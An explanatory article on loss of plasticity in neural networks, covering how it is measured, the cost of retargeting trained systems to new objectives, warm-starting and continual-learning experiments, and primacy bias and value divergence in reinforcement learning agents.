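# Loss of plasticity in trained neural networks and the cost of giving them new objectives

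## What plasticity is and how its loss is measured

A neural network's plasticity is its ability to learn from new data, or toward a new objective, with a given amount of further training. Loss of plasticity is a decline in that ability as earlier training goes on. It can happen while the network keeps everything it has already learned, so scores on familiar tasks don't reveal it. Plasticity matters in practice because it affects how much it costs to change a trained system. The usual way to absorb a lot of new data is to discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that each such retraining of a large language model could cost millions of dollars in computation.

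### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Before training, the weights are small random numbers.

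Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is how the loss on a small batch of examples would change with each weight. An optimizer then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a method called gradient descent. Each such step is an update, and the learning rate scales its size. Some optimizers, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients, so the state of a training run includes more than its weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run.

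Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge general dataset, then fine-tune the resulting weights on a smaller set of examples to suit the model to an application or a safety policy. Plasticity is about how good a starting point trained weights are for this kind of further training. A large network is not necessarily a good starting point. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that a billion-parameter network may be able to represent a rich class of functions, but if all its units are saturated (their outputs barely respond to their inputs), gradient descent cannot find those functions.

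Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from its own experience instead of a fixed dataset. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that picks actions, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. Many agents also train a network to estimate value, meaning the total future reward to expect from a state or an action. Nobody supplies the correct values. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for the current state $s_t$ toward

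$$r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next state, shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The target therefore moves whenever the network changes. The policy changes as well, and with it the states the agent gets to see. This is non-stationarity, change over time in the inputs or targets, and it arises even if the environment itself never changes.

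Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. The replay ratio is the number of weight updates per step in the environment. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) gives a ratio of 0.25 (one update for every four steps) for the original DQN, an agent that plays Atari games, and 1 for SAC, a common algorithm for simulated robots. With a higher ratio, the agent learns more from each step, but the network also trains more heavily on the data collected so far.

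### Forgetting, and the older finding about late words

Loss of plasticity, in which a network has trouble learning new tasks, is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks ruins performance on old ones. Psychologists demonstrated forgetting in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to a digit. It readily learned to add two, but after a single round of that practice it could no longer add one. Fixing one problem can cause the other. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites PackNet, which protects old tasks by freezing units and eventually has no free units left to learn with.

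Research on loss of plasticity also has roots in psychology. People recognize and produce words they learned early in life faster than words they learned late. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, reproduced this effect in small networks by adding some patterns to the training set later than others. The early patterns stayed in the training set throughout, yet the network never learned to distinguish the late patterns as well as the early ones. Its hidden units showed signs of a gradual loss of plasticity. In *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson summarize the mechanism as the tendency of units, with more training, to leave the range in which their output responds linearly to their input.

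Smith and colleagues then trained a small network on 200 random patterns, all present from the start rather than introduced in stages, and found that the later a pattern was learned, the larger its final error (a correlation of 0.749). They summarized this as "the patterns that get to the weights first, win." The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because some patterns may be easier, and an easier pattern would be learned both earlier and more accurately. Smith and colleagues noticed that the patterns most similar to the rest tended to be learned first. *Modeling reading development*, which presents a later model of learning to read, addressed this objection with additional simulations. It attributed the effect to gradual exposure together with changing plasticity, and ruled out uncontrolled differences in ease of reading as the explanation.

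Deep learning researchers encountered the problem in practice around 2020, when they tried "warm-starting", which means training a network on part of a dataset and then on all of it once the rest arrives. Berariu and colleagues reproduced one such experiment with an 18-layer image classifier and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs. Training the network on half of the set and then on all of it led to lower accuracy on unseen images than training the same network on the whole set from random weights. This is surprising because one would expect the head start to help, or at worst to make no difference.

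### Failing to fit, and fitting but generalizing worse

The warm-started classifier had no difficulty with its training data, so Berariu and colleagues distinguished several ways a network can fail to learn. It may be unable to lower its training loss on a new task, or may lower it only slowly. It may also fit the new data perfectly and still do worse on examples it has not seen. Later papers mostly use the terms trainability, for the ability to reduce the loss on new training data, and generalizability, for the ability to do well on unseen data after fitting.

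Researchers use the word "plasticity" inconsistently. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean only trainability, and a network has lost it when it cannot optimize its objective as effectively as a randomly initialized network. Other papers use the word to mean generalizability. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes the relation between the two as unsettled. Trainability does not guarantee generalizability, but a network that cannot fit new data has nothing to generalize from, which is why *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) treats trainability as a prerequisite.

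A trained network can fit new data as well as a fresh one and still generalize worse. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this most clearly in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*. They trained image classifiers on as little as a tenth of a dataset, with up to half the labels replaced at random, and then trained the same networks on the full, clean data. These warm-started networks reached near-perfect training accuracy, as fresh ones did, but their test accuracy was lower. Four methods designed to preserve trainability made the training loss fall faster, but none improved test accuracy. Measuring training loss alone would therefore miss the problem. Similarly, a system given a new objective could match every training example of the new behavior and still apply it badly to new cases.

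### Three ways to measure the loss

The most direct way to measure loss of plasticity is to train one network on a sequence of tasks, with the same amount of training on each, and record how well it does on each new task. A falling score means worse learning only if the tasks are equally hard. Dohare and colleagues met this condition with Continual ImageNet, a long sequence of two-way image classification tasks drawn from one pool of classes.

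Even when tasks are equally difficult, what a network learned on earlier tasks can help it with later ones, so its scores reflect both useful knowledge and lost plasticity. In many of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, performance first rose and then fell, and plasticity may well have been declining during the rise. Scores are even harder to interpret in reinforcement learning because the agent generates its own data. A falling score may mean that the network has stopped learning well or that the agent has stopped visiting informative states.

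**Comparison with a fresh network.** When tasks get harder over time, a network trained from scratch on the current task shows how much of the decline comes from the task. Dohare and colleagues did this with an image classifier that received five new classes at a time, and kept the old classes in training so that forgetting could not affect the result. The formal definition that Klein and colleagues propose rests on the same comparison. Leaving out their allowance for interventions such as resets, it is

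$$C = c(O(\theta)) - c(O(\theta^{\text{init}})),$$

where $\theta$ are the trained weights, $\theta^{\text{init}}$ are random ones, $O$ is an optimizer, possibly with a limited budget, and $c$ is the loss on the new task. A positive $C$ means that the fresh network ends up better.

The measured gap between warm-started and fresh networks depends on the training settings in $O$. When Berariu and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold in the second stage of training, the gap shrank substantially, so some of the apparent damage to the weights was a poor match between the weights and the training settings. The gap also depends on the update budget, since a pretrained network can be ahead of a fresh one after a thousand updates and behind it after a million. Berariu and colleagues set no limit on updates, so they measured final performance rather than learning speed.

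Whether pretraining helps or hurts can also depend on the amount of new data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) reports that pretraining helped when data for the new task were scarce, but that small pretrained models could not match models trained from scratch when data were plentiful. The paper calls this "ossification" and leaves open whether large models would behave the same way.

**A probe task on copies of checkpoints.** Here the experimenter saves checkpoints during the main run, trains a copy of each on the same held-out task and then discards the copies. The main run never sees the probe, and every checkpoint faces the same test. Lyle and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, define the plasticity of weights $\theta_t$ as

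$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \mathcal{L}}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss drawn from a family $\mathcal{L}$ of probe tasks, $\theta_t^*$ are the weights after a fixed amount of training on it, and $b$ is the loss of some trivial baseline. The change since the start of training is $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{P}(\theta_0)$. A negative value means that plasticity has fallen, and $b$ cancels out.

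Lyle and colleagues measure plasticity by training a network to fit essentially random numbers. They generate these targets by multiplying the output of another, randomly initialized network by 100,000 and applying a sine function, then give the network being tested 2,000 updates to fit them. A value network's average prediction drifts away from zero as the agent improves, while a fresh network predicts values near zero. Targets centered on zero would therefore give the fresh network an advantage unrelated to its ability to learn, so they shift the targets to match each network's current average prediction.

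Random targets test whether a network can change its outputs in arbitrary directions, which is not much like any task people care about. On more natural tasks, the network's prior knowledge again affects how well it learns. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models on Vietnamese, which they chose for its distance from the training languages. Differences in transfer between languages still often obscured the loss of plasticity they were looking for. The researchers also reset the optimizer before each task so that they would not mistake the effects of stale running averages for a defect in the weights.

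Few papers check whether a short probe gives repeatable results. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, did so with small networks and a probe of 100 updates. They repeated measurements on the same checkpoints and computed the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.996 for probe tasks similar to the network's latest training task and 0.964 for tasks that used parts of the input irrelevant to earlier training. For tasks that nearly reversed the latest one, it was 0.781, below the 0.80 they had required in advance, though averaging three repeats raised the reliability to 0.940. This is a problem for research on new objectives, since a single short probe was least reliable when the new objective opposed the old one.

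A probe describes the network at one moment in training, so its timing also matters. In some runs, Hofmann and Mäder gave the 25 least active units in each hidden layer new random weights every 400 updates. The probe detected the change immediately afterwards but not 100 or 200 updates later, and at 300 it showed a weak effect that they could not explain. Lyle and colleagues also note in their 2024 paper that a loss of plasticity need not be permanent.

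Even the choice of score can change how checkpoints rank. Hofmann and Mäder record how far the loss falls during the probe, while Lyle and colleagues record where it ends. A checkpoint that already does fairly well on the probe has less room to improve, so it looks worse on the first score and better on the second. Klein and colleagues conclude that the field has no agreed way to measure plasticity loss across settings, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

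### The cost of a new objective

Retargeting is further training that makes an already trained system pursue a different objective. Its cost can be expressed as a ratio:

$$\text{retargeting cost} = \frac{\text{updates (or examples) the trained network needs to reach a set score}}{\text{updates (or examples) the reference network needs}}$$

The reference for measuring plasticity loss may be a fresh network or an earlier checkpoint of the same run, and the choice matters a great deal. In an invented example, three networks train on the same new objective until they reach the same score.

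| Starting point | Updates needed | Cost relative to fresh network | Cost relative to early checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh network | 10,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Early checkpoint | 2,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Late checkpoint | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The late checkpoint needs less than a third of the updates that a fresh network needs, so it is still the better starting point. It has nevertheless become harder to retarget, because it needs 50% more updates than the early checkpoint did. A network that learns worse than a fresh one must have declined since initialization, but a network that has declined since an earlier checkpoint can still learn faster than a fresh one, as the table shows.

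Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. The warm-starting experiments compare trained networks with fresh ones. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare each language model with itself after its first pass through the training languages, so even if their measure declines, the model may still learn Vietnamese faster than a fresh network would. *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?* (2021) also varies the amount of earlier training. It reports that training to the best score on the original task was not the best preparation for a new one, and that excessive training even reduced the accuracy networks reached when they relearned their original task from a few examples.

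Few papers report a retargeting cost in this form. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports a related measure, how much an AI agent's score on held-out tasks improves per $1,000 of learning cost. That figure keeps falling if spending continues after the score has leveled off, so the paper's main measure stops at the point where a fitted learning curve has made 90% of its rise. Counting the updates needed to reach a fixed score avoids this problem, but the result depends on which score is chosen. Lee and colleagues' warm-started classifiers fitted their new training data almost perfectly, so their retargeting cost would be finite if the target were set on training accuracy. If the target were a fresh network's test accuracy, those that never reached it would have no finite cost.

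## Performance over long sequences of tasks

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) ran the warm-starting experiment that Berariu and colleagues later reproduced, with half of each dataset in the first stage. They tried an 18-layer residual network (ResNet), a standard design in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, as well as a plain three-layer network and logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Besides CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With Adam as the optimizer, accuracy on held-out images was as follows, in percent:

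| Classifier | Starting point | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | Random weights | 78.0 | 41.4 | 93.6 |
| ResNet | Warm start | 74.4 | 35.0 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network | Random weights | 39.4 | 11.6 | 76.7 |
| Three-layer network | Warm start | 36.1 | 9.9 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | Random weights | 33.8 | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Logistic regression | Warm start | 33.3 | 9.9 | 22.2 |

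Warm-starting lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on CIFAR-100, but by almost nothing on the easier SVHN. With plain gradient descent on CIFAR-10, the drop was 4.5 points (51.7% against 56.2%). Warm-starting hardly affected logistic regression, because its loss surface is convex and gradient descent heads for the same minimum from any starting point. Even a few passes through half of the data were enough to lower the final accuracy, though Ash and Adams had hoped that a shorter first stage would avoid the damage.

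Some combinations of batch size and learning rate closed the gap, but with those settings the warm-started network took about as long to train as a fresh one, even without counting the first stage. If the target is a fresh network's test accuracy, the retargeting cost in training time was therefore about 1. The final weights of these networks had little correlation with their weights at the start of the second stage, which suggests that the second stage mostly erased what the networks had learned in the first.

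Ash and Adams used a constant learning rate and no data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Later work suggests that these choices matter. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, closed the gap on CIFAR-10 by holding the overall size of the weights constant and raising the learning rate again partway through training. Their networks reached the same accuracy whether the first stage had used 10%, 50% or all of the images. The second stage lasted as long as the first, so the experiment shows that a warm-started network can recover its accuracy, but not that warm-starting saves time.

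More familiar remedies have had mixed results. Ash and Adams found that a penalty on large weights narrowed the gap between warm-started and fresh networks but didn't close it. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), such penalties closed the gap in most small networks but brought no advantage in VGG-16, a larger one. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), dropout, which turns off random units during training, raised accuracy by 10.9 points in warm-started networks and 10.1 points in fresh ones, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

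### Continual ImageNet

A warm start involves only one change in the data. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) explained why earlier evidence did not settle what happens after many changes. One earlier study covered only ten tasks and gave its classifier new output units with each one. Most of the classifier's decline disappeared once the experimenters removed the old units. The evidence from reinforcement learning was stronger but harder to interpret. Dohare and colleagues therefore wanted a plain classification problem with thousands of tasks. The final version of their study appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

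Dohare and colleagues built a sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large database of labeled photographs. They took 1,000 classes, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and paired the classes at random, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The network had three convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, followed by three ordinary layers. They ran each setting 30 times.

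The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The 2023 preprint reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The learning rate affected how accuracy changed over the sequence more than it affected the final accuracy. At a rate of 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks and later fell below the linear network. At lower rates, it improved for a while before declining to just above the linear network's accuracy. One of the researchers independently reproduced the experiment to rule out a programming error.

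Before each task, Dohare and colleagues set the weights leading into the two output units to zero, which could have helped the network by in effect signaling that the task had changed. They did this because it is standard practice for problems of this kind. They left it out of their other experiments, where plasticity also declined. The linear network has only an output layer, so this reset makes it start every task afresh, which is why it provides a stable baseline.

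Continual ImageNet is scored by accuracy on unseen images, so a drop in the score could come from a loss of trainability, a loss of generalizability, or both. Dohare and colleagues attribute the drops in their study largely to a loss of trainability, and say it is unclear whether the two problems share a cause.

### Class-incremental CIFAR-100

Earlier learning is of little use to a network in Continual ImageNet, since each pair of classes is new. It is much more useful in the second experiment, in which a classifier receives five new classes at a time while keeping the old ones. Dohare and colleagues used an 18-layer ResNet with its usual training aids: batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network), data augmentation, a penalty on large weights, and a learning-rate schedule that restarted whenever classes were added. The network trained for 200 passes through the data at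 each of 20 stages.

Up to 40 classes, the incrementally trained network was more accurate than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. It then fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Dohare and colleagues compare this to the drop from removing a notable advance such as batch normalization. The procedure warm-starts the same network 19 times with a much better training recipe than Ash and Adams used, so crude training alone does not explain the warm-start effect. If the experiment had stopped at 40 classes, the results would have suggested that earlier training only helps.

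### Adam, dropout and normalization

To test many variations with little compute, Dohare and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in the same random way, and the network sees each image once. The score is the share of images the network classifies correctly as they arrive, so it measures how fast the network learns. Over 800 tasks, accuracy first rose and then fell steadily. It fell even when each shuffle was kept for a million examples.

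Several of the most successful tools in deep learning made matters worse on this problem:

- Adam, which is the default optimizer in reinforcement learning, caused a loss severe enough for Dohare and colleagues to call it catastrophic.
- Dropout at 10%, a typical rate in practice, led to a larger decline than no dropout. At 3% it made almost no difference.
- Online normalization, a variant of batch normalization for data that arrive one example at a time, improved accuracy at first but later led to a sharper fall.

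These results may not carry over to other problems or other kinds of normalization. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that layer normalization, which rescales signals within each layer separately for every example, kept agents' performance on training levels from declining but had an inconsistent effect on unseen levels.

### The simulated ant

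In the third set of experiments, an agent controls the eight joints of a simulated ant-like robot. It earns reward mainly for moving forward and loses reward for large actions and hard contact. It learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains on recent experience and is designed to limit how far each round of updates changes the policy. Developers also use PPO to align language models with human feedback.

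In one version, Dohare and colleagues changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps, drawing each new value from a hundredfold range, so the agent had to relearn how to walk. Averaged over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then performed worse and worse.

In the other version, the friction never changed. Average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, and in a run of 50 million steps it never learned to walk efficiently again. The non-stationarity that comes from the agent's own learning is therefore enough to cause the decline, even without a change of task. Researchers typically stop such experiments after 3 million steps, just before the decline begins. Dohare and colleagues also saw notable declines in two other simulated robots, in runs of up to 100 million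 steps.

In the constant-friction experiment, the ant forgot a good way of walking and then could not learn one again. Only the second failure suggests loss of plasticity, and it could also have occurred because an ant that fails every episode collects little useful data. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) offers more direct evidence. As PPO agents trained on Atari games and simulated robots, their networks became worse at fitting random targets, a test that does not depend on the data an agent collects. The decline was worse under stronger non-stationarity.

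The optimizer, Adam, causes part of the collapse on the ant task. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the second average adjusts much more slowly, so a sudden large gradient produces a very large update. When Dohare and colleagues made both averages adjust at the same speed, PPO did much better on the changing-friction ant, but it still declined after the first two changes in friction. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), PPO with Adam declined over long runs in a number of simulated-robot tasks but not in others.

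Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the problem to the way PPO explores. For tasks like the ant's, the network outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ for each state $s$, and the agent samples its actual action $a$ from a normal distribution around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy's gradient with respect to the network's weights is built from the term

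$$\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, J(s)^\top \xi, \qquad \xi = \frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma},$$

where $J(s)$ describes how the average action responds to the weights. The sampled action usually lies about one standard deviation from the average, so $\xi$ keeps roughly the same size however small $\sigma$ becomes. The factor $1/\sigma$ does not. As $\sigma$ shrinks during training, the gradients grow, and the curvature of the loss grows even faster, in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. A learning rate that was safe early in training can then be far too high.

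On this account, the ant's collapse has as much to do with vanishing exploration as with the history of the weights. Grieco and colleagues found that $\sigma$ significantly affected the loss of plasticity in their experiments, and they argue that existing remedies work partly by influencing it. But $\sigma$ cannot be the whole explanation, because *No Representation, No Trust* also reports collapse in Atari agents, which choose from a fixed list of moves and have no $\sigma$.

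### Agents that cycle through Atari games

A large replay buffer might help an agent hold up better than PPO, which keeps little past experience. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN. Rainbow played five Atari games in a fixed order, for 20 million frames each, and then started again with the first game. Abbas and colleagues never reset its weights or emptied its buffer, but the buffer held only a million frames, so new frames soon replaced those from earlier games.

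Rainbow played relatively well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score, until it showed no improvement. Forgetting explains why the agent had to start over each time it returned to a game, but not why it then learned less well than it had the first time. Abbas and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during each visit to the game Alien. By the tenth visit they moved only 20% as far as on the first, although the loss had become large and most of the units in the later layers had become inactive. In an agent that played only Alien for the same total time, the weights still moved 75% as far.

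The same decline appeared with a cycle of ten games and with the older DQN, but the evidence is more limited than for Continual ImageNet. Each curve averages five runs, because the experiments took more than a month, and Abbas and colleagues caution that their results cannot show that such failures always occur. Their comparison with a fresh agent is also idealized, because they reused the scores from Rainbow's first visit to each game instead of training a new agent for every visit.

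### Similar tasks, gradual change and larger networks

Switching from one Atari game to another changes the images, the rules and the scale of the rewards. Abbas and colleagues also tested Rainbow on a milder change, cycling it through different modes of a single game. In Breakout its performance deteriorated, most of all in modes that add new controls. In Freeway it recovered faster on each return to a mode and beat its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders its performance held up in all modes but one. Similarity between tasks seems to protect an agent somewhat, but Abbas and colleagues found it hard to tell in advance which tasks are similar enough.

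A network can lose plasticity even when successive tasks are very similar. Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents to collect jewels in small mazes, with 100 mazes in each round, all drawn from the same distribution. Agents that kept their weights from round to round did worse on the current mazes than agents that started each round with random weights. When Juliani and Ash added the new mazes to the old ones instead of replacing them, earlier training helped somewhat on the training mazes but hurt performance on unseen ones, which shows that the warm-start effect also occurs in reinforcement learning.

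Loss of plasticity depends on how suddenly a task changes as well as how much it changes. In one experiment in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, a small network had to memorize random labels for MNIST images, with new labels for each task. After 50 sudden relabelings, its training accuracy had fallen from 100% to chance. When the old labels faded into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect, with at most a minor decline late in the sequence. Larger steps did more harm. Standard tests with abrupt changes may therefore overstate loss of plasticity in systems whose data drift slowly.

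Networks can still lose plasticity when the task changes gradually. In another experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the only slow change was a single bit of the input flipping at regular intervals. The networks' errors still rose over 3 million examples with each of six common activation functions (the fixed nonlinear function in each unit), though much less with some than with others. These networks had only five hidden units, far fewer than networks in practical use.

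Most of the networks in this research are small, and larger networks decline less. On the shuffled MNIST images, the decline was most pronounced with 100 units per layer, but it still occurred with 10,000. Architecture may also matter. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) reports a significant decline over long task sequences in image classifiers built on the transformer, the architecture behind language models, although these classifiers outperformed a plain network. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), by contrast, a transformer with access to stored past examples showed no decline on small problems and improved as the number of tasks grew. The paper conjectures that this transformer learned new tasks from the examples in its input. If so, it may not have needed to change its weights much, and its success would be weak evidence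 that they were still plastic.

The number of tasks may be the most important difference between these experiments and the way developers adapt language models. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) describes a language model with half a billion parameters that was fine-tuned on math problems, short programs and general questions in turn, with 20 passes through each set. The loss of plasticity was limited, with later tasks only mildly harder to fit. Dohare and colleagues had expected this because, in their experiments, the damage accumulated over many tasks and the first few tasks often benefited from earlier learning. They therefore do not expect plasticity-preserving methods to improve ordinary fine-tuning by much. They did not test this on language models because a systematic study would have required too much computation.

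## Primacy bias: overfitting to early experience in reinforcement learning

Early in training, an agent that practices a single task can lose much of its ability to learn. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) attributed this to primacy bias, which they defined as overfitting to early experience in a way that harms later learning. A network overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on others. The name comes from psychology, where it refers to people's tendency to rely too much on the first facts in a series.

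### How early data comes to dominate

The bias can start when the replay buffer is nearly empty, because every update then uses the same few steps from an almost random policy. If the network overfits those steps, the agent acts badly and collects poor data, which makes the mistake harder to correct. The early steps also stay in the buffer, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent samples them more often than later ones because the buffer fills gradually.

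A rough calculation shows how uneven this is. Suppose an agent makes $R$ updates per step in the environment, each on a batch of $B$ steps drawn at random from everything collected so far. By time $T$, it will have used a step collected at time $i$ about

$$\sum_{t=i}^{T} \frac{RB}{t} \approx RB \ln\frac{T}{i}$$

times. With one update per step and batches of 256, after a million steps the agent has used the 1,000th step about 1,770 times and the 500,000th about 180 times. A higher replay ratio multiplies both numbers equally, but it also means that the network trains much more on the first few steps before newer ones arrive.

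Uneven sampling is probably not the whole explanation. One agent that Nikishin and colleagues tested kept only its latest 100,000 steps, and another sampled some steps more often than others. Both still improved when the researchers periodically reset part of the agents' networks to new random weights.

### Heavy priming and the failing agent's buffer

Nikishin and colleagues tested how much damage early data could do by training SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In a condition they called heavy priming, the agent collected 100 steps, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained at the usual one update per step. After almost a million new steps, it still had not recovered. Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, but the experiment shows that training too much on early data can do lasting harm.

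A second experiment tested whether the problem was the data or the network. With nine updates per step, SAC performed poorly on the same robot. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it. Similarly, an agent that had to swing up a pole and was rewarded only for success was making no progress, although it had reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts.

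The buffer experiment shows that the failing agent's networks caused its failure, but it doesn't show that overfitting was the reason. The new agent had both fresh weights and a large, varied buffer from its first update, so it skipped the stage in which scarce data could do damage. SAC also consistently succeeded with 32 updates per step on a task in which a simulated cheetah runs, so frequent updates are not always harmful.

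### Value estimates that diverge

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) proposed a different explanation. They repeated heavy priming on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. Their SAC agents collected 1,000 random steps and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. More priming delayed learning but did not prevent it.

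During priming, the agents' value estimates started reasonable and then became extremely large. Rewards on this task lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor was 0.99, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The estimates were wrong even for the steps in the buffer, where a network that had only overfitted would have been accurate.

The errors probably begin with actions the agent has never tried. SAC's value network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, its temporal-difference target is

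$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the current policy would take in the recorded next state $s'$. The agent may never have taken $a'$ in $s'$, so its value is a guess. Training also pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated values, which tends to select guesses that are too high. Those guesses raise the targets, the targets raise the estimates, and the higher estimates raise the next targets. Normally the agent would eventually try the overrated action and find that it earned less than expected. During priming it collects no new data, so nothing corrects the error. SAC does train two value networks and use the lower of their estimates, but this standard precaution was not enough.

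Hussing and colleagues tested parts of this explanation. When they kept the policy close to the actions in the buffer, the estimates still diverged, but much less. Divergence almost disappeared when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent with momentum, which continues partly in the direction of earlier updates. It got worse with RMSProp, which scales updates by past squared gradients, as Adam does, but has no momentum. They therefore suspect that Adam's scaling amplifies the errors. They used a smoother activation function than ReLU for this comparison, because with ReLU and plain gradient descent the policy network also seemed to become unstable.

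Their remedy changes one line of code. The value network's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, which the output layer multiplies by weights $w$. Hussing and colleagues first scaled that list to length 1:

$$Q(s,a) = w^\top \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert_2}.$$

The estimate then never exceeds the length of $w$, so the earlier layers cannot inflate it. With this change, value estimates did not diverge during 100,000 priming updates, and the agent began learning as soon as priming ended.

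The change also helped in normal training. On a standard set of simulated-robot tasks, with 8 or 32 updates per step, agents with normalized features did significantly better than unmodified agents without resets. With 8 updates per step, their average score was comparable to that of standard agents with resets and 32 updates per step. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, standard SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while the normalized agent performed very well with one update per step.

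### How much of the original finding survives

Hussing and colleagues' results support the claim that too much training on early data can cause lasting damage, but they cast doubt on overfitting as the main cause and on the idea that the damage is always permanent. The two priming experiments used different tasks and amounts of data, so both results can be correct. Some of Hussing and colleagues' agents did get stuck, after the features in their value networks collapsed to very few independent dimensions. The same may have happened to the four-legged robot.

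Divergence is also less tied to early training than the name "primacy bias" suggests. In normal training on a humanoid running task, with 32 updates per step, values diverged at arbitrary times, not only near the start. Hussing and colleagues suspect that divergence depends on how well the data cover the possible states and actions, rather than on how much data the agent has.

The two explanations overlap, however. Nikishin and colleagues had already seen values diverge in one of their agents and found that resets fixed the problem. They also defined primacy bias broadly enough to include several causes. Value divergence does not explain everything, because resets still improved the normalized agents at 32 updates per step. Some of that improvement came from resetting only the policy network, which did not use the new normalization.

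In the follow-up paper *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) directly measured the errors on untried actions. They trained an agent on the dog-walking task and held back 5% of its steps from training. The value network was less accurate on these steps than on its training data, and less accurate still when the simulator replayed the same states with the current policy's actions. Ordinary overfitting would explain only the first gap.

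They then trained a second network to predict what the environment would do, and used it to replace 5% of each batch with predicted outcomes of the current policy's actions. This closed the second gap and kept learning stable at high replay ratios. The benefit disappeared when the predicted outcomes were for random actions instead, so adding more data was not enough. Resets barely helped these agents, and Voelcker and colleagues found no evidence that primacy bias affected them. They do not rule it out in other environments or with other kinds of networks.

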